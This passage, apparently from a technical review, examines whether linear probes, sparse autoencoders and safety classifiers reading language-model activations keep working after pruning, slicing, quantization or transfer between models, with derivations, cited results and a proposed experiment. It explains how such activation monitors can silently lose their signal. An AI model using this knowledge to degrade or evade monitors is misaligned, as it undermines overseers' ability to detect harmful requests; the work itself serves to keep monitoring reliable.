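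None of these experiments shows how a probe would do on a narrower model. Fine-tuning changes the value of every coordinate but removes none, so each probe weight still has a coordinate to multiply, and the coordinates largely keep their old arrangement. Residual-stream pruning removes coordinates, and retraining then changes the rest. The small losses Tsatsos measured might indicate the effect of that retraining, but not the effect of removing coordinates.

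### Whether pruning removes the information

Sometimes even a probe trained anew on the pruned model does worse, because pruning has made the information harder to read. Fu, Li and colleagues (*Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, 2025) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, first on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then on a copy with half of its weights set to zero. The statements covered six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical elements, and came in plain and negated forms.

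The researchers chose the weights to remove with Wanda, a common method that needs no retraining. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the inputs it receives:

score of a weight = |weight| × length of the vector of its inputs over many tokens

Wanda then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. It can therefore remove a large weight whose inputs are always tiny rather than a small weight whose inputs are large.

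On every set of statements, the probe trained on the pruned model was less accurate than the probe trained on the original. Each probe was trained and tested on the same model, so changed positions can't explain the difference. Fu and colleagues also measured the ratio of the distance between the true and false statements to the spread within each group. This ratio kept falling as they removed more weights, moderately up to 50% and sharply at 65%. The best layers for a probe stayed at around 10 to 15 throughout.

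The probes' accuracy depended on which weights were removed as well as how many. To protect the information, the researchers first removed fewer weights from the layers where true and false statements lay furthest apart. The probes did worse than when the same share was removed from every layer, apparently because this method removed important weights from other layers. A revised method that also protected the early layers did better, reaching 88% accuracy with half of the weights removed.

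This is good evidence that pruning can weaken the signal a probe needs even when the hidden dimension stays the same. Removing coordinates could have a larger effect, because a narrower stream has less room for information. But the effect could also be smaller, because Fu and colleagues tested pruning without retraining, while the developers of Minitron and similar models retrain them extensively after removing coordinates. Retraining that restores most of a model's abilities may also restore the distinction the probe detects.

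### Old feature dictionaries on pruned models

A probe tests for one property, so its success is little evidence about the rest of the activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tests more of it. An SAE is a small network that represents an activation as a combination of a few active features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands, and then rebuilds the activation from them. If an SAE trained on the original model can still rebuild a pruned model's activations, those activations must still lie largely along directions in the old dictionary. This test requires both models to have the same width, because the SAE's first matrix, like a probe's weight vector, is built for a fixed number of activation entries.

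*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied published SAEs to pruned versions of two small Google models. It compared Wanda with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. The table gives the share of the activations' variance that the published SAE failed to reproduce and the pruned model's perplexity. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Pruning method | Weights removed | Unexplained variance | Perplexity |
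|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0% | 0.011 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude | 20% | 0.015 | 94 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude | 30% | 0.024 | 333 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude | 50% | 0.077 | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda | 30% | 0.016 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda | 50% | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0% | 0.267 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude | 30% | 0.369 | 2,359 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude | 50% | 0.533 | 303,290 |
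| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda | 30% | 0.283 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda | 50% | 0.373 | 904 |

At the same level of pruning, the old SAEs always worked better on models pruned with Wanda than on models pruned by magnitude. Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs can still be used after pruning with Wanda up to about 50%. Gemma 3, however, became unusable long before that, so there would be little reason to monitor it. Its perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, while the unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%.

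At 30%, the two measures even disagree about which method did less harm to Gemma 3. The SAE rebuilt the activations better after Wanda pruning, but the model predicted text better after magnitude pruning. (The figures for Gemma 2 are odd from the start. Borobia and colleagues suspect that their short test texts inflated its perplexity before pruning.)

Explained variance can mislead here because a few coordinates of the residual stream often have very large values. Tsatsos declined to interpret angles between unscaled activations for that reason. An SAE that reproduces the largest coordinates well will explain most of the variance, even if it misses a small difference that a probe depends on. A drop in the number of active features is one sign of such a loss. When half of Gemma 3's weights were removed by magnitude, the average number of active features per activation fell from 11.4 to 4.5,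 although the SAE still explained 92% of the variance.

Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and looked for features that matched those of SAEs trained on the originals. After Wanda had removed half of the weights, they found matches for 71% of the features in Llama-3.2-1B and 31% in Gemma 3. These figures are hard to interpret because fewer than 4% of the features matched when the researchers trained two SAEs on the same model from different random starts. A pruned model can't be more similar to the original than an unpruned copy is, so much of the agreement probably comes from using the same random start for both SAEs.

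The same problem weakens the paper's claim that rarely active features survive pruning better than frequently active ones. Training adjusts a feature mainly when it is active, so rarely active features may stay closer to their shared starting point.

The reconstruction test with the published SAEs doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that zeroing a moderate share of individual weights leaves much of the old arrangement of the activations in place. The tests covered only models with one or two billion parameters, without retraining, and the hidden dimension never changed.

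### Hidden states change less than generated text

The contrast between Gemma 3's intact-looking activations and its ruined predictions fits a more general finding. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, compared the effects of pruning on tasks that need a single answer and on tasks that need written text. They removed either eight attention blocks or eight MLPs from Mistral-7B:

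| | Full model | Without 8 attention blocks | Without 8 MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice tests, average | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Text-generation tests, average | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

The model without eight MLPs could still choose between given answers but could no longer write a correct one. A version of Mistral adapted for document search also kept most of its ability. Its average score fell from 58.9 to 53.4 without the attention blocks and to 56.8 without the MLPs. This result is the most relevant to probes because such a search compares the final hidden states of the query and the document without generating text.

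To find out where the damage arises, He and colleagues pruned one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a time and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The hidden states stayed very similar, except at the first and last layers. The logits, which are the scores the model computes from its last hidden state for every token in its vocabulary, also stayed very similar. But the probabilities the model derives from the logits often changed a lot.

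The conversion from logits to probabilities explains this. It uses an exponential function, so raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. He and colleagues show that for small changes the shift in the probabilities, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence, is approximately

Var(Δz) / (2T²)

where Δz is the change in the logits, Var is its variance weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and T is the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is. The model then picks a token and reads it back as input for the next step. If pruning changes one token, all later steps start from a different text, and the errors build up.

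This build-up affects probes on the model's response but not probes on the prompt, where the original and pruned models process the same tokens. With eight attention blocks removed, the pruned Qwen model's hidden states resembled the original's much more closely at the first generated token than at later ones. I would therefore expect a probe on prompts to work better after pruning than a probe on responses, though He and colleagues didn't test any probes.

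High cosine similarity is also weaker evidence for a probe than it seems. For a small change Δh, He and colleagues give the approximation

1 − cosine similarity ≈ ‖Δh⊥‖² / (2‖h‖²)

where Δh⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to h, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. Because the formula squares the change, a sideways shift of 20% of the vector's length lowers the similarity by only 0.02. Take h = (10, 1) and a probe with w = (0, 1) and a threshold of zero. The score is 1. If pruning turns the activation into (10, −1), the cosine similarity is 0.98, but the score is −1 and the verdict reverses. A property that accounts for a small part of the activation can change completely while the vector as a whole barely moves.

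He and colleagues removed layers and individual weights without retraining, and always kept the hidden dimension the same. Their method cannot compare models of different widths, because cosine similarity pairs the entries of two vectors just as a probe pairs entries with weights. Tsatsos's angle measurements and reconstructing activations with an old SAE have the same limitation. To repeat these measurements on Minitron 8B, researchers would first have to decide how its 4096 activation entries correspond to the 6144 of its parent.

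## Can the classifier be carried over exactly when the pruning is known?

Whoever prunes a model can record how its remaining entries correspond to the parent's, and that record is enough to calculate new probe weights without labelled prompts or further training. If the pruning only rotated the residual stream, the new probe would give exactly the same scores as the old one. Removing directions from the stream usually makes an exact match impossible, but the size of the error can also be calculated.

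### Deleted coordinates

In the simplest case, which includes the Minitron models before their retraining, pruning keeps some coordinates of the stream and deletes the others. Write K for the kept coordinates and R for the removed ones. The old score is then

score = w_K·h_K + w_R·h_R + b

The pruned model no longer supplies h_R. The developer can run ordinary text through the parent, record the average μ_R of the removed coordinates, and use that average in their place:

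w′ = w_K  and  b′ = b + w_R·μ_R

The new score differs from the old one by w_R·(h_R − μ_R), which averages to zero over the sample. The correction removes a constant shift but can't restore differences between prompts. In the earlier example with four coordinates, the deleted entry was 2 for one prompt and 4 for the other, so both prompts now score 0 instead of 1 and −1.

Correlations between coordinates allow a better estimate. If a deleted entry is always twice a surviving one, the developer can double the deleted entry's weight and add it to the surviving entry's weight without changing the probe's output. In general, the developer can fit a regression on the parent's activations that predicts the deleted entries from the surviving ones, h_R ≈ A h_K + c. The probe then becomes w′ = w_K + Aᵀw_R with b′ = b + w_R·c.

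Deleting coordinates makes the probe easy to adjust but can ruin the model. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) removed the columns with the smallest norms, and perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. Their method first rotates the residual stream so that the deleted directions carry little of the signal.

### Why a rotation leaves the model unchanged

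A rotation here means multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, for which QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I. It can change every coordinate of a vector but preserves the vector's length. Rotating the activations would change what most neural networks compute, because their nonlinear functions act on each entry separately. In a transformer, however, those functions are inside the blocks, and each block multiplies its input by a matrix before applying them. Between blocks, the stream is only added to and normalised.

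Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length, apart from a constant factor. Rotating a vector and then normalising it gives the same result as normalising first:

N(Qᵀh) = QᵀN(h)

For example, a quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3). Dividing by the length, 5, gives (−0.8, 0.6), which is a quarter turn of (0.6, 0.8), the original vector divided by its length.

Now write a block as W_out σ(W_in N(h)), where σ stands for everything between the block's input and output matrices. Ashkboos and colleagues build the rotation into the weights:

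| Part of the model | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of a token | e | Qᵀe |
| Input matrix of each block | W_in | W_in Q |
| Output matrix of each block | W_out | QᵀW_out |
| Final matrix that produces the logits | W_head | W_head Q |

The first block now receives Qᵀh. Its input matrix computes W_in Q QᵀN(h), which equals W_in N(h), so the input to σ is unchanged. The output matrix rotates the result, so the sum in the stream is Qᵀ times the old sum. The same happens at every later block. The final matrix undoes the rotation, so the model's predictions are identical, although each coordinate of the stream now represents a different quantity.

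The matching probe has weights Qᵀw, and its score is exact for every input:

(Qᵀw)ᵀ(Qᵀh) = wᵀQQᵀh = wᵀh

This also works if someone has shuffled the coordinates to hide a model's origin, provided the developer knows the shuffle, because a shuffle is an orthogonal matrix too.

RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which would interfere with the rotation, so Ashkboos and colleagues first move these scales into the next input matrix. The older LayerNorm, used in Meta's OPT models, also subtracts the average of a vector's entries. They move this subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. The model's predictions stay the same, but removing the average from the stream changes the output of a probe on the raw stream unless the probe's weights sum to zero.

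### Choosing the directions to remove

Rotation alone saves no memory. To decide what to cut, Ashkboos and colleagues run calibration text through the model and compute the second-moment matrix

C = average of hhᵀ over the tokens

For any unit vector u, uᵀCu is the average of (u·h)², often called the energy along u. Principal component analysis finds d perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of C, and ranks them by energy. The d − k directions with the most energy form the columns of a matrix V, and the other k form the columns of U (unrelated to the MLP matrix of that name).

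With Q = [V U], the first d − k entries of the rotated activation are Vᵀh and the last k are Uᵀh. SliceGPT deletes the last k entries and the corresponding rows and columns of the weight matrices. The energy lost is the trace of UᵀCU, which is the minimum possible when removing k perpendicular directions.

The damage varies between models. Removing 30% of the hidden dimension without retraining raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 5.47 to 8.12, but raised OPT-66B's only from 9.33 to 9.85.

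### The probe after slicing

What follows is algebra rather than the result of a published experiment. The pruned activation is Vᵀh, so the natural choice for the new probe is

w′ = Vᵀw

with the old constant b. Together V and U cover the whole space, which means that VVᵀ + UUᵀ = I. The old score therefore splits into

wᵀh + b = wᵀVVᵀh + wᵀUUᵀh + b

The new probe computes the first and last terms. Its error, the old score minus the new one, is

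wᵀUUᵀh

Squaring this and averaging over the tokens gives

mean squared error = (Uᵀw)ᵀ (UᵀCU) (Uᵀw)

Uᵀw contains the probe's weights along the removed directions, and UᵀCU contains the energy there. For principal components, UᵀCU has zeros off the diagonal, so the formula becomes a sum over the removed directions:

λ₁(u₁·w)² + λ₂(u₂·w)² + … + λ_k(u_k·w)²

where λ_j is the energy along u_j. Suppose one removed direction has an energy of 0.04 and the probe's weight along it is 3. It adds 0.36 to the mean squared error, which alone would mean a typical error of 0.6 in the score. That matters if most prompts score within 1 of the threshold, and hardly at all if they score 10 away from it.

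The carried-over probe reproduces the old scores exactly on the calibration text only if each removed direction has no energy or no weight in the probe. Otherwise, w′ = Vᵀw gives the closest linear approximation to the old scores for a fixed b, because UᵀCV = 0, which means the kept coordinates carry no linear information about the removed ones. Adding wᵀUUᵀμ to b, where μ is the average activation, removes the average error.

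A developer can calculate all this on the parent before pruning. C must come from the activations the probe will read. General web text may contain few requests for help with a cyberattack, so a direction with little energy on web text may have much more on such requests.

### A cut that keeps 99% of the energy and loses the property

Take a stream with two coordinates and four equally common activations: (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The property is present when the second coordinate is positive. A probe with w = (0, 1) and a threshold of zero classifies all four correctly.

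The energy is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Principal component analysis keeps the first axis, which holds 100/101 of the energy, or 99%. The carried-over weight is Vᵀw = 0, so the new probe gives every input a score of 0. By the formula, the mean squared error is 1 × 1² = 1, which is the entire mean square of the original scores.

Training a new probe doesn't help. The pruned activations are 10, 10, −10 and −10, and each value occurs once with the property and once without it, so any classifier gets half of them wrong. If the property had depended on the first coordinate instead, the same pruning would not have lowered the probe's accuracy.

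Real probes will probably do better than this, because training usually penalises large weights, and a probe needs large weights to rely heavily on a low-energy direction. But the example shows why a developer can't infer from "99% of the energy" that a particular probe will work.

### Choosing directions by their effect on the output

Energy is also an imperfect guide to what the model itself needs. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, a paper from September 2026, therefore estimate how strongly each direction affects the model's predictions. For a small change Δ in an activation, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

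½ ΔᵀHΔ

H is a d × d matrix of sensitivities. If uᵀHu is large, a small push along u changes the predictions a lot. Removing the directions in U changes h by −UUᵀh. After replacing each token's own sensitivity matrix with the average H, Thrash and colleagues arrive at this quantity to minimise:

Tr(UᵀCU · UᵀHU)

where Tr is the trace. For a single direction this is (uᵀCu)(uᵀHu), energy times sensitivity. If every direction were equally sensitive, it would reduce to SliceGPT's rule. In the example with four inputs, this method would keep the second coordinate if the output were more than a hundred times as sensitive to it as to the first, as measured by H.

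Minimising the expression directly is slow when U has many columns, so Thrash and colleagues form the matrix τC + H/τ and select the k directions with its smallest eigenvalues for removal. They repeat this for five values of τ and remove the set that gives the lowest value of the original expression. For Llama-3.1-8B, the whole calibration took 74 minutes on one GPU, compared with 63 for SliceGPT.

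The table shows their results after removing 30% of the hidden dimension from five instruction-tuned models without retraining. Accuracy is averaged over seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Model | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy, SliceGPT | Accuracy, output-aware | KL, SliceGPT | KL, output-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 | 1.58 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 2.01 | 1.43 |
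| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Mistral Nemo | 70.1 | 54.0 | 55.8 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 73.0 | 61.8 | 64.9 | 1.49 | 1.23 |

The new method had the lower KL divergence for every model at every level of pruning, but the gain in accuracy is modest. SliceGPT lowered these models' accuracy by 11 to 16 points, and the output-aware choice of directions recovered 2 to 3 of those points.

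### Preserving the output may not preserve the probe

The probe's error formula has the same form as this objective, with H replaced by wwᵀ:

(Uᵀw)ᵀ(UᵀCU)(Uᵀw) = Tr(UᵀCU · UᵀwwᵀU)

Both expressions weight lost energy by sensitivity, but one uses the sensitivity of the model's predictions and the other uses the sensitivity of the probe's score. Output-aware pruning therefore protects a probe to the extent that the predictions and the score depend on the same directions. A probe for harmful requests might benefit, since a model that refuses such requests must use similar information to do so.

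Other probes detect information that hardly affects the next token. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that the residual stream contains more than the model's predictions reveal, and that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. For such a probe, the output-aware method could do worse than SliceGPT. In the four-input example, if the property depended on the first coordinate but the output ignored it, SliceGPT would keep that coordinate and the output-aware method would remove it.

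Experiments at an unchanged width suggest this concern is realistic. When Fu and colleagues removed half of a model's weights with Wanda, perplexity rose from 8.28 to 11.97, and the average accuracy of logistic probes newly trained to detect truth fell from 90% to 78%. They also tried OWL, which varies the share of weights removed from layer to layer. Perplexity was slightly worse, at 12.24, but all four types of probe were 2 to 3 points more accurate than after Wanda. For some types this gain is within the variation between runs, but for the type that varied least, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.8%, with a standard deviation of about half a point.

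*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) examined thousands of features. Duan rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B to fewer bits and fed the resulting activations to a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. Each of the autoencoder's features works much like a probe, with its own weights and threshold. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its values before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9 over 500,000 tokens. With 7-bit weights, perplexity improved by 5.6%, but 18.7% of the active features failed this test. The improvement may be noise, since 8-bit weights made perplexity 2.6% worse, but an operator who checked only perplexity would not have noticed the failed features.

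Duan also removed 16% of the weights by magnitude, which raised perplexity by 6.1%, while 6-bit rounding raised it by 4.0%. Despite the similar perplexities, 39% of the features survived the pruning and 51% survived the rounding. After 6-bit rounding, 92% of the top quarter of features by peak activation survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. Weak signals were therefore the most vulnerable, as we would expect from the error formula for a method that cuts low-energy directions. Most failures were partial, however, and at 6 or 7 bits no feature's correlation fell below 0.5.

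The reverse can also happen, since He and colleagues found hidden states that barely changed while the output probabilities changed a lot. A developer who wants to keep a probe therefore has to test the probe itself.

If the probe already exists when the pruning starts, a more direct remedy is to put the direction of w into V and choose the remaining directions as usual. Then Uᵀw = 0, and slicing at that layer causes no error in the score. This uses one dimension out of thousands, and a dozen probes would use at most a dozen. Neither SliceGPT nor the output-aware method does this, but it follows directly from the formula.

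### Does the size of the cut determine the damage?

These calculations would matter less if the new hidden dimension alone determined how well a pruned model works. Xu, Alazraki and Mandic (2025), in *How Can Representation Dimension Dominate Structurally Pruned LLMs?*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, claim something close to this. If SliceGPT removes a fraction s of the hidden dimension, they propose that

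ln(original perplexity) / ln(pruned perplexity) = 1 − s

They tested the relation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, and one line they fitted, 0.96 − 1.08s, is indeed close to 1 − s.

But the derivation doesn't support the formula. It starts from the entropy of the activations, a measure of how spread out their values are. A text of l tokens has l × d activation entries, and Xu and colleagues assign the same entropy to each, so pruning multiplies the total entropy by 1 − s. They then define perplexity as 2 to the power of the entropy, which gives their relation.

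Perplexity depends on the model's predictions, not on the entropy of its activations. Doubling every activation would raise this entropy but barely change the predictions of a model with RMSNorm. The entries of the activation vector also don't all have equal entropy after SliceGPT's rotation, which sorts them from most to least energy.

The derivation also implies the opposite of the published formula. If pruning multiplies entropy by 1 − s, it multiplies the logarithm of perplexity by the same factor, so pruning should improve the model. For an original perplexity of 10 and a cut of 30%, the derivation gives 10^0.7, or about 5. The published formula inverts the ratio and gives 10^(1/0.7), or about 27. The formula is therefore at best an empirical rule. To test it on other models, the comparison below sets predictions calculated from the formula against observed values from Ashkboos and colleagues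 and Thrash and colleagues.

| Model, with 30% of the hidden dimension removed | Original perplexity | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B, SliceGPT | 9.33 | 24.3 | 9.85 |
| Llama-2-7B, SliceGPT | 5.47 | 11.3 | 8.12 |
| Llama-2-70B, SliceGPT | 3.32 | 5.6 | 5.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SliceGPT | 11.76 | 33.8 | 57.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, output-aware | 11.76 | 33.8 | 30.14 |

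The models in the last two rows have the same parent and the same hidden dimension, but one has almost twice the perplexity of the other. The calibration text also affects perplexity. When Thrash and colleagues repeated the SliceGPT cut with another collection of web text, perplexity was 36.77 instead of 57.17.

Xu and colleagues also propose that ln(pruned accuracy / original accuracy) is proportional to 1 − s. This can't be right as written, because without pruning the logarithm is 0 while 1 − s is 1. Their fitted lines are instead roughly proportional to s, with slopes that depend on the test. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 30% cut leaves about 55% of the original accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and about 75% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense. Part of this gap arises because guessing scores higher on PIQA, but the hidden dimension doesn't determine accuracy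 by itself. It would be even less useful for predicting a probe's error, which depends on w.

### Why the carried-over probe is rarely exact

The error formula assumes that the pruned model computes Vᵀh, where h is the parent's activation. That is true only if nothing before the probe's layer has changed. SliceGPT and the output-aware method cut the stream from the start, so every block receives an altered input and adds an altered output. At the probe's layer the pruned model has Vᵀh + ε, and the error becomes

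wᵀUUᵀh − wᵀVε

The developer can calculate the first term from the parent alone, but has to run both models on the same text to find the second. Putting w into V removes only the first term, so even a protected probe wouldn't be exact.

A further difficulty is that the basis changes from block to block. Ashkboos and colleagues had planned to use one rotation for the whole model, but they found that the activations at different blocks weren't aligned. They gave each block its own rotation and added a matrix between blocks to convert the stream from one basis to the next. At full width this matrix is also a rotation and loses nothing, but after slicing it is V_newᵀV_old, which loses anything outside the directions that the next block keeps.

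Suppose the stream has two dimensions, each block keeps one, and the directions kept by the first two blocks are 30° apart. A signal of 10 along the first block's direction shrinks to 8.7 when projected onto the second's. If the third block keeps the same direction as the first, the signal there is only 7.5, although it would still be 10 in the parent. A probe also needs the V for the exact point where it is applied, because a neighbouring block's V would give it the wrong weights.

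Both methods compute each basis from the activations of the partly pruned model, so V fits the altered stream better than it fits the parent's. This probably helps the model, but it means the parent's C gives only an estimate of the energy that the cut removes.

Retraining after pruning changes the activations again. Ashkboos and colleagues retrained lightly, on about 5,000 sequences from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. With a quarter of its hidden dimension removed, the small model Phi-2 averaged 65.2% accuracy after this retraining, compared with 72.2% before pruning. Ordinary retraining doesn't constrain the stream to stay close to Vᵀh, and Minitron-style retraining on billions of tokens can move it much further. Vᵀw is then only a first guess at the new classifier, and its threshold may be wrong even if it still ranks prompts well.

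No published experiment appears to have tested a carried-over probe on a model with a pruned residual stream, so how good a guess it is remains unknown. Fu and colleagues come closest, but they pruned individual weights and left structured pruning to future work. The safety classifiers that Sawtell and colleagues trained on Llama Guard 3 1B are somewhat encouraging, because that model descends from one with a pruned residual stream. But these classifiers were new, so they show only that a narrow, heavily retrained model can hold the necessary information, not whether an old probe would still work on it.

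The missing experiment would be easy to run, because SliceGPT's code is public and slicing a model takes one to three hours on a single GPU. Researchers could cut a model by 10%, 20% and 30%, and compare Vᵀw with a newly trained probe at each step, before and after retraining the model. This would help distinguish information that was lost from information that only moved.

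## Can a classifier be transferred through a map learned from unlabelled text?

Developers who download a pruned model usually have no record of what was cut, and long retraining can make even a complete record unreliable. They can instead run the same ordinary text through both models and fit a regression that predicts one model's activations from the other's. The text needs no labels, so they don't have to collect new examples of the property the probe detects. In the most direct test so far, probes moved between unrelated models this way ranked texts far better than chance, but made two to four times as many ranking errors as probes trained on the target model.

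### Fitting the map

Call the source model A and the target model B. The developer picks a layer in each, runs several thousand texts through both, and stores a pair of activations, h_A and h_B, for each text. An affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, then estimates one from the other:

h_A ≈ M_{B→A} h_B + c_{B→A}

Ridge regression finds the matrix M and the constant c that minimise

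sum over the texts of ‖h_A − M h_B − c‖² + α‖M‖²

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The first part is the prediction error. The second part penalises large entries, which keeps the map from fitting accidents of the sample. The developer tries several values of α and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out texts.

Pairing activations is simple if both models use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Pruned models normally keep their parent's tokenizer, but models from different companies have different ones. One might split "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", and the other into "unhelp" and "ful". An activation depends only on the text up to and including its own token, so the activations at "un" and "unhelp" are a bad pair because they depend on different amounts of text. The second tokens end at the same character, so the developer can pair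 their activations, or use one activation from the end of each text.

### Probes and steering directions follow different rules

The source's probe computes w_A·h_A + b. The target provides h_B instead of h_A, so the developer substitutes the map's estimate:

w_A·(M_{B→A} h_B + c_{B→A}) + b = (M_{B→A}ᵀ w_A)·h_B + w_A·c_{B→A} + b

This is a linear probe on the target, with

w_B = M_{B→A}ᵀ w_A  and  b_B = b + w_A·c_{B→A}

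Moving the probe from A to B requires the map from B to A, because the probe's weights were trained on A's activations and only B's are available. The same substitution works for the more elaborate probes described earlier. The developer replaces their first matrix, W, with W M_{B→A}, adjusts the constant and leaves the rest unchanged.

A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding δ to h_A changes the estimate of h_B from M_{A→B} h_A + c_{A→B} to M_{A→B}(h_A + δ) + c_{A→B}. The constant cancels, which leaves

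δ_B = M_{A→B} δ

To transfer a steering direction, the developer applies a map from the source model to the target model, and fits it separately from the target-to-source map because a map between models of different widths has no inverse.

Transferring a probe with the rule for steering vectors gives the wrong score. Suppose the target computes the same two quantities as the source, but its first coordinate is ten times as large, so that h_A = (2, −3) corresponds to h_B = (20, −3). A probe with w_A = (1, 1) gives the source a score of −1. The map from B to A divides the first coordinate by ten, so w_B = (0.1, 1), and the target's score is also 2 − 3 = −1. Applying the forward map to the probe would instead give (10, 1) and a score of 197. For steering, (10, 1) is correct, because adding (1, 1) in the source has the same effect as adding (10, 1) in the target. The two rules agree only if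 the map is a rotation.

### One probe needs only one regression

Llama-2-7B has a hidden dimension of 4096, and one of the Sheared-LLaMA models pruned from it has a hidden dimension of 2560. With the first as the source and the second as the target, the matrix between them has 4096 × 2560 entries, or about 10.5 million. A developer with a single probe can get the same result by fitting 2,561 numbers, which are the weights and bias of a new probe on the target.

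To see why, collect the activations in two matrices, X_A and X_B, with one row per text, and subtract the average from each column. The ridge solution is then

M_{B→A}ᵀ = (X_BᵀX_B + αI)⁻¹ X_BᵀX_A

Multiplying both sides by w_A gives the transferred probe:

w_B = (X_BᵀX_B + αI)⁻¹ X_Bᵀ(X_A w_A)

X_A w_A is the list of the old probe's scores on the texts, minus their average, so the right-hand side is the ridge regression of the old scores on the target's activations. The constants are also the same, because both methods make the average new score equal to the average old score on the fitting texts.

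So the developer can run the old probe on the source, record one score per text, and train a linear model to predict these scores from the target's activations. For 12,800 texts, this means storing 12,800 scores instead of 52 million activation entries from the source. The developer still needs the same amount of text, because each of the map's 4096 rows is a separate regression with 2,561 unknowns, and all of them use the same texts.

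The equality holds only for the same texts and the same α. The direct regression may work better because the developer can choose α to best predict the score rather than the whole activation. The equality fails for a nonlinear probe, but the developer can still apply the old probe to the mapped activations.

On a model with a freshly sliced residual stream, the regression should give nearly the same weights as the projected probe Vᵀw. Unlike that formula, it also accounts for later retraining and changes in earlier layers.

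| | Full map | Regression on old scores | New probe from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs labelled texts | No | No | Yes |
| Needs the source model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Numbers to fit, 4096 to 2560 | About 10.5 million | 2,561 | 2,561 |
| Also works for other probes | Yes | No | No |
| Can correct the old probe's mistakes | No | No | Yes |

A developer who still has the labelled texts should normally train a new probe. This takes one pass of those texts through the target model, and the new probe can use information that the old one missed. Regression on the old probe's scores makes sense if the labels are lost, confidential or expensive and only a few probes need to be transferred. The full map is worth fitting if there are many probes or the developer expects to add more later. A developer with only a few labelled texts could also transfer the old probe first, then use the labels to adjust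 and check it.

### Models of different sizes from one family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between a smaller and a larger model in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They used up to 180,000 web texts per pair. They trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty for any change in an activation after mapping it to the other model and back. This penalty makes the equality with a single regression only approximate for their maps.

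They first tested whether the other model could run on the mapped activations. They computed the early layers of one model, mapped the result, and used the other model's later layers to predict the next token. The table gives the prediction loss (lower is better).

| | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
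| Larger model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Small to large | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Large to small | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Small to large and back | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Large to small and back | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

Mapping activations from the small model to the large one and back barely raises the loss, because the wider activation can hold everything in the narrower one. The reverse round trip raises it more, most of all in Gemma, where the width drops from 3584 to 2304 and the loss rises from 2.36 to 2.66. The one-way results are worse still, and in every family the larger model did worse with mapped activations than the smaller model did by itself.

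Probing is an easier task because it requires only one number from the activation. Chen and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on Pythia 70M and moved them to Pythia 160M. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the moved probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model.

They also transferred probes that read between 1 and 50 features of a sparse autoencoder. Most of these beat probes on random features, but they did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. When retrained on the target using the same transferred features, the probes recovered nearly all of their accuracy. The transfer had therefore preserved the information, but the probes needed new weights to use it.

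Mapping upward also has a mathematical limit, because a map from 2304 numbers to 3584 can produce activations that vary in at most 2304 directions. When Chen and colleagues moved whole autoencoders from the smaller models to the larger ones, the share of variance that the autoencoders failed to reproduce rose from 0.21 to 0.42 in Gemma and from 0.17 to 0.52 in Pythia. They attribute part of the increase to the limit on directions.

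The limit matters little for a single probe moved to a wider model, because the probe uses only one direction. It matters more for a probe moved from a parent to a pruned model, because the map has to rebuild the parent's 4096 numbers from the pruned model's 2560 and can't recover information that pruning erased.

### Probes moved between model families

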